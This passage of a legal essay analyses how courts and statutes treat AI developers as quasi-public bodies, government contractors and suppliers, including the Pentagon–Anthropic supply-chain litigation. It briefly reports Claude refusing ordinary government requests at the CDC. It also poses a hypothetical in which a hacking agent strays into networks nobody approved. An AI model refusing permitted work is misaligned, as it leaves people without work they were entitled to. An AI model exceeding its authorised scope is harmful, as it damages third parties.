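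*Datafin* goes further than *Halleck* because a function can be public in England even if governments have never exclusively performed it. But the panel in *Datafin* regulated companies that had never agreed to its authority, whereas a developer that refuses a customer is only declining to sell its own product. English courts are also reluctant to review relationships that rest on contract. In 1993 the Court of Appeal refused to review a decision by the Jockey Club, which controlled British horse racing, partly because the club's power over racehorse owners came from their agreement.

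An English court would probably not review a developer's refusal to give a bank access to its model if the refusal was simply a commercial choice. It might review a refusal if the government had left the developer to decide which power companies should have the model and the energy regulator then penalised those without it, because the developer would in effect be deciding who could comply with the law. If a minister wrote the list of companies to be given access, the bank could challenge the minister's decision directly.

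The courts have taken a narrower view of who must respect human rights. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds private bodies that perform "functions of a public nature". In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a private company wanted a resident to leave its care home, where the council was paying it to look after her. The House of Lords held by 3–2 that the Act did not bind the company, which was providing a commercial service under a contract. The result resembles *Blum*, which also involved private homes and public money. Parliament reversed *YL* for publicly arranged care the following year, but the decision still favours private contractors that provide other services.

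### The case for regulating AI like a utility

Since *Nebbia*, a legislature has been able to regulate a business like a railway without showing that it resembles one. Whether it should do so for AI is a question of policy. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that it should. They divide the industry into layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, and argue that a few companies dominate important parts of it. Large firms have an advantage because training a leading model costs a great deal before the first sale, while serving one more customer costs little. Narechania had earlier argued that some machine-learning markets may be natural monopolies, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

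Companies that operate in more than one layer can also favour their own businesses. For example, a cloud provider with its own model could charge rival developers more for chips or serve them last. The remedies Narechania and Sitaraman consider include rules against discrimination between customers, limits on owning businesses in several layers, and a publicly run alternative. These tools come from the law of railways, telephones and electricity and are meant to apply before anyone proves an antitrust violation.

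The argument is strongest for a model that customers need for their own protection. Taft observed in *Wolff* that businesses in his third group usually provided something indispensable and could have exercised arbitrary control over the public without regulation. A developer comes close to that description if it alone decides which banks can find their flaws before criminals do. It might favour banks that buy its other products, or large banks whose executives it knows. A law could require it to publish its criteria, charge similar customers similar prices, and give the Ohio credit union reasons and an appeal.

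### Competition, innovation and dangerous customers

Critics can reply that AI is not a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete with one another and with Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi. According to Anthropic, weaker models could also find the flaws behind the June export order. A credit union refused by one developer may be able to buy something nearly as good from another. *Nebbia* shows that competition does not take away a legislature's power to regulate, but competition makes regulation less necessary. This argument is much weaker during the months when one developer is well ahead in a skill such as finding flaws.

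Utility regulation can also protect established companies from cheaper rivals. The Milk Control Board prosecuted Nebbia for charging too little. Roberts cited an earlier ruling that let a state stop private hauliers from undercutting the public carriers that competed with them. Developers that had spent billions on training and wanted to recover the money might press an AI regulator for similar protection if it set prices. Rules against discrimination carry less of this risk, because they leave the general level of prices to the market.

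A duty to serve might also discourage developers from offering a product at all. Waite wrote in *Munn* that an owner could escape public control by giving up the business. If a developer that supplied 40 banks had to supply every bank that applied, it might keep the flaw-finding model for its own use. The 40 banks would then lose their protection, and the credit union would be no better off.

The hardest problem with requiring developers to serve everyone is that they need to refuse dangerous customers. A company that says it is a security firm may be a front for criminals or a foreign intelligence service. The FTC might treat selling a model that customers could misuse, without checking who they are, as an unfair practice. A duty to serve everyone could therefore require conduct that another law forbids. However, common carriers have never had to accept every request. A railway could refuse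 to carry dangerous goods, and the FCC's rules for leased cable channels combined equal access with bans on certain uses.

Those rules were easier to apply because they concerned what the customer sent. A developer often has to judge who the customer is and what it may do later, sometimes from signs that would mean little to an outsider. Under *NARUC*, this kind of individual decision separates a private seller from a common carrier. Giving detailed reasons for a refusal could also show a criminal how to pass the next check.

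A narrower duty would avoid some of these difficulties. The developer could still refuse anyone on security grounds, but it could not refuse a bank for being small or for buying its other software from a competitor. An independent reviewer could see the developer's confidential reasons and report only whether they were genuine. The developer would remain a private company that chooses its customers, though the law would mainly limit its reasons for refusing them.

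## When the customer is a government

A developer that sells a model to a government agency may hope to share the agency's legal immunity. The agency may try to use its spending to influence the rest of the developer's business. In both situations, courts often ask whether the government acted as a state or as a trader, a distinction that began with lawsuits against cities.

### Governmental and proprietary activity

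In January 1841 a flood broke a dam that New York City was building on the Croton River for its new water supply, and the water swept away property downstream. Bailey, one of the property owners, sued. The city argued that it shared the state's immunity because it had built the dam under a state statute for the public's benefit. In *Bailey v. New York* (1842), the state's supreme court ruled for Bailey. It held that a legislature gives a city some powers for public purposes and others for the city's own advantage, and it treated the waterworks as a business like one run by a private water company.

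Courts across the country came to hold cities liable for proprietary activities, such as selling water or gas, and usually immune for governmental ones, such as policing. They disagreed about sewers, parks and hospitals. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug had run aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark. The Supreme Court called the distinction a "quagmire" and refused to use it to decide whether the federal government was liable. Some states still use the distinction. Texas classifies many activities by statute instead of leaving the decision to judges, listing garbage collection as governmental and running a public utility as proprietary.

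The Supreme Court tried a related test in 1976, when it held that Congress could not set wages for state employees who performed "traditional governmental functions". It abandoned the test nine years later in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), a case about overtime pay at a public bus company. By then, lower courts had protected a city's airport and a highway authority, but not a government telephone system or the regulation of traffic.

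Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted with the majority in 1976, could find no principle that explained these results. A test based on tradition would ignore new public services, and it was no easier to say which services only a government could provide. He also objected that the test let unelected judges decide which state policies deserved protection. His opinion for a 5–4 majority rejected the test as "unsound in principle and unworkable in practice".

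Since *Garcia*, a state agency generally has to obey federal wage law whether it runs buses or prisons. The distinction between types of government function never helped private firms much. A private water company whose dam burst in 1841 would have had no immunity to claim, no matter how many people it supplied.

### Foreign states as traders

Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in US courts, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976 makes an exception for commercial activity that has a sufficient link to the United States. Judges must decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature and ignoring its purpose.

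*Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) concerned bonds that Argentina had issued as part of a plan to stabilise its currency and then postponed paying. Argentina argued that it had been making economic policy. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, replied that private companies issue bonds too, so Argentina's motives didn't matter. By the same reasoning, he wrote, a contract to buy army boots or even bullets is commercial, but restricting the exchange of foreign currency is not, because a private company cannot do it.

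A foreign intelligence service that buys access to a Californian developer's model makes a commercial purchase, even if it wants the model for spying. If it doesn't pay, the developer can probably sue it in California. The service may still be immune from suits over the spying itself. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by an American in Maryland who said that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. He relied on a separate exception to immunity, for personal injuries, which applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly acted from abroad.

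### The spyware company that claimed immunity

A company that sells spyware to a government does not share that government's immunity. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, a private Israeli company, for using WhatsApp's servers to plant its Pegasus spyware on about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that its customers were foreign governments, which used Pegasus against terrorists and serious criminals, and that it was immune as those governments' agent.

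In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's immunity defence. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act alone determines which entities have immunity, and that an entity qualifies only if it is a foreign state or a state's "agency or instrumentality". That term covers organs of a state and companies that a state directly owns. NSO was neither, regardless of what its customers did with Pegasus. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

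In December 2024 the trial judge found NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. WhatsApp had presented evidence that a customer needed only to enter a phone number and that NSO's system did the rest. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, but she permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

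Unlike NSO, a developer directly owned by a foreign government could claim immunity as an instrumentality of that government. It would still lose that immunity in most disputes over its sales, because private companies also sell access to models.

### Defences for American contractors

Companies that work for US agencies have some protection, but it depends on what the government approved or ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot had drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a defective design if

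1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A developer would struggle to meet the first condition with a general-purpose model. Officials cannot meaningfully approve the billions of numbers that make up a model the way they can approve a drawing of a hatch, and an agency that buys the same product as everyone else has specified very little. The defence would be stronger if the agency had ordered the particular feature that caused the harm, such as the removal of a filter.

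An older defence, from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), protects a contractor from liability for doing what the government validly authorised it to do. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired a marketing company to send recruiting texts, but had approved sending them only to young people who had agreed to receive them. José Gomez, who was about 40, said he received one without having agreed. The Supreme Court held that a contractor loses this protection if it breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

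In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), the Court reduced the practical value of the *Yearsley* defence. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, where detainees said the company had made them clean without pay. The trial judge rejected GEO's *Yearsley* defence, and GEO tried to appeal immediately. The Court held that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor must wait to appeal until the trial court has finished with the case. A developer could therefore have to hand over its test logs and go through a trial before an appeal court considered whether the government had authorised the developer's actions.

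In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), an American soldier, Winston Hencely, sued the military contractor Fluor after a suicide bomber who worked for one of its subcontractors badly injured him at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan. He accused Fluor of supervising the bomber poorly. The Court let his state-law claims proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. Working for the military in a war zone is therefore not enough to protect a company from such claims.

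All these defences concern liability for harm. None of them takes a contractor outside a regulator's authority.

### Buying and regulating

Like any customer, a government chooses its suppliers and sets conditions on its purchases. Two Supreme Court cases about labour relations show when those conditions become regulation. Federal law governs most private labour relations and leaves little room for states to make their own rules.

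*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) concerned a Wisconsin law that barred companies from selling to the state for three years if they had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The state argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the ban had nothing to do with the quality or price of what Wisconsin bought. It punished companies for their conduct elsewhere, so in substance it was a second penalty for breaking federal law.

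In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a state water authority won because the Court unanimously held that it had acted as a buyer. The authority was carrying out a court-ordered clean-up of the harbour, expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and required every contractor to accept an agreement with the unions that ruled out strikes. A private developer with a large building site might want the same agreement. The Court reasoned that the authority's condition covered one project and served to get that project finished.

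The federal government can also exceed its legal authority as a buyer. In 1995 President Clinton barred federal agencies from signing large contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the order down a year later, partly because it would have changed how those companies treated employees with no connection to government work.

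### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a disagreement over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

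Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

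### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). That statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read it as a law against covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

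The government first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but dropped that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that a company does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms.

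She also found procedural errors. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

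On the Constitution, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. The government cited cases that give public bodies more latitude over the speech of their employees and contractors. Lin replied that those cases apply when a government uses its contractual power, for example by ending a contract. Because the government had banned Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to stop dealing with it, she treated its actions as an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more favorable to the government.

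The boycott is the clearest example of regulation in the dispute. Under Hegseth's announcement, a company that made tyres for army trucks could not have used Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. Like Wisconsin's ban in *Gould*, the boycott penalises conduct unrelated to what the government buys. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

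### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that in April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They upheld it two to one on 25 September.

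National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute is worded differently. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. A supplier's motives don't matter under this reading. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the other statute, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

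| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Final words of the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* therefore wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

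The majority has a good argument from the words "any person", which plainly include an American company with no hostile intent. Its reading of "manipulate" is more doubtful, because the word ends a list of hostile acts and judges often read a general word in that position as covering similar things. According to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A company that sells the Pentagon a database with a 500-user limit controls its product in that sense. The statute still requires the Pentagon to show that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would do. Under the majority's reading, ordinary contractors would depend mainly on those conditions for protection.

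The evidence about Claude also supports the majority's reasoning less than it first seems to. Lin found that the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the majority relied on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates, and on the model's past refusals of government requests. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic resolved the problem. But the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a developer with strong views about certain uses might train the next version to refuse them.

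The two rulings interpret different statutes, so their statutory holdings can both stand, but they are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns.

The surviving designation is also much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. This is closer to *Boston Harbor* than to *Gould*, since the condition concerns what the Pentagon buys and how contractors make it. Contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers, and the Pentagon gains no authority over Anthropic's sales to banks. The designation still puts considerable commercial pressure on Anthropic, because many companies will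 find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of only their Pentagon work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its active judges. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad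 Interpretation*, written after the September decision, mentions no further action in California since Lin made her injunction permanent.

### The AI Act and national security

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor (Article 2(3)). This exclusion depends on purpose, which US judges must ignore when they decide whether a foreign state acted commercially. If a European army buys a system for choosing targets, the purchase is commercial under *Weltover*, but the system falls outside the AI Act.

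The EU AI Act excludes AI systems only if they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Recital 24, a provider that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act, although the Act doesn't apply to an army's use of that system for defence. If an army lends a purely military system to a civilian agency for flood relief, the Act covers the new use. Police work counts as civilian here, so the Act covers a system for detectives even if soldiers use the same one.

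The exclusion also mentions only systems, but the duties that matter most to frontier developers concern models. A developer that sells French companies access to a model with systemic risk in March becomes the model's provider then. If it also sells access to the French defence ministry in June, it must still test the model and report serious incidents. It could not easily avoid these duties by giving the ministry a special version, because the Commission would regard a version from the same training run as the same model.

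The case is harder when a developer trained a model from the start for a defence ministry and never offered it to anyone else. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't cover such a model, but the ministry would point to another part of Article 2(3), under which the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when a state made telecoms companies keep customers' data for security purposes, because private companies were the ones keeping it. The AI Office could argue that a private developer's safety duties are similar. The Court has not yet had to decide this question, and it might well hesitate to let the Commission inspect a model built for one country's national security.

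### One model, three customers

Suppose a Californian developer has a model that can find flaws in computer networks and use them to break in. The developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access to a bank in Frankfurt, the US Department of Energy and the intelligence service of an EU country.

| | Bank | Department of Energy | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sale commercial? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
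| Is the customer immune in US courts? | No | Yes, unless Congress has waived immunity | Not for the purchase, but probably for spying from abroad |
| Can the developer use the customer's status in its defence? | No | Only for what the department validly authorised or specified | No |
| Does the AI Act cover the customer's use? | Yes | Not if the use and its results stay in the United States | No, if the use is exclusively for national security |

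If a bank buys the model to test its own network and the agent strays into a payment company's servers, the payment company can sue the bank and the developer under ordinary law. The sale also places the model on the European market, if the developer had not already done so, and counts as deployment under California's SB 53.

The Department of Energy might ask the developer to test the networks of 20 pipeline companies that have agreed to be tested. If the agent damages one of these networks while following the department's instructions exactly, the developer has a reasonable *Yearsley* defence. If the agent breaks into another company's network that nobody had approved for testing, the developer is in much the same position as the marketing company that texted Gomez. It would also have to defend the case to the end before it could appeal a ruling that the defence did not apply.

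The developer remains subject to the FTC Act because the department's immunity does not cover the developer's business. The department may require extra safeguards in the version it buys. But unless a statute gave it the power, using the contract to stop the developer from selling to the Frankfurt bank would raise the same objections that defeated Hegseth's boycott.

If a foreign intelligence service used the model to break into the phone of a journalist in California, her suit against the service would probably fail, given the Ethiopian case. Her claim against the developer would resemble WhatsApp's claim against NSO, because the developer's servers would have carried out each step. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies, but not by foreign ones. An export licence, if one were needed to supply the service, would not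 make the developer immune either.

The journalist would still have to prove her case. NSO built Pegasus to enter phones without their owners' permission, whereas the developer sold a model that also protects banks, and the developer might not have known about the attack. Her claim would be stronger if the developer had helped choose the target or ignored clear warnings in its logs, and much weaker if it had only licensed the weights to the service.
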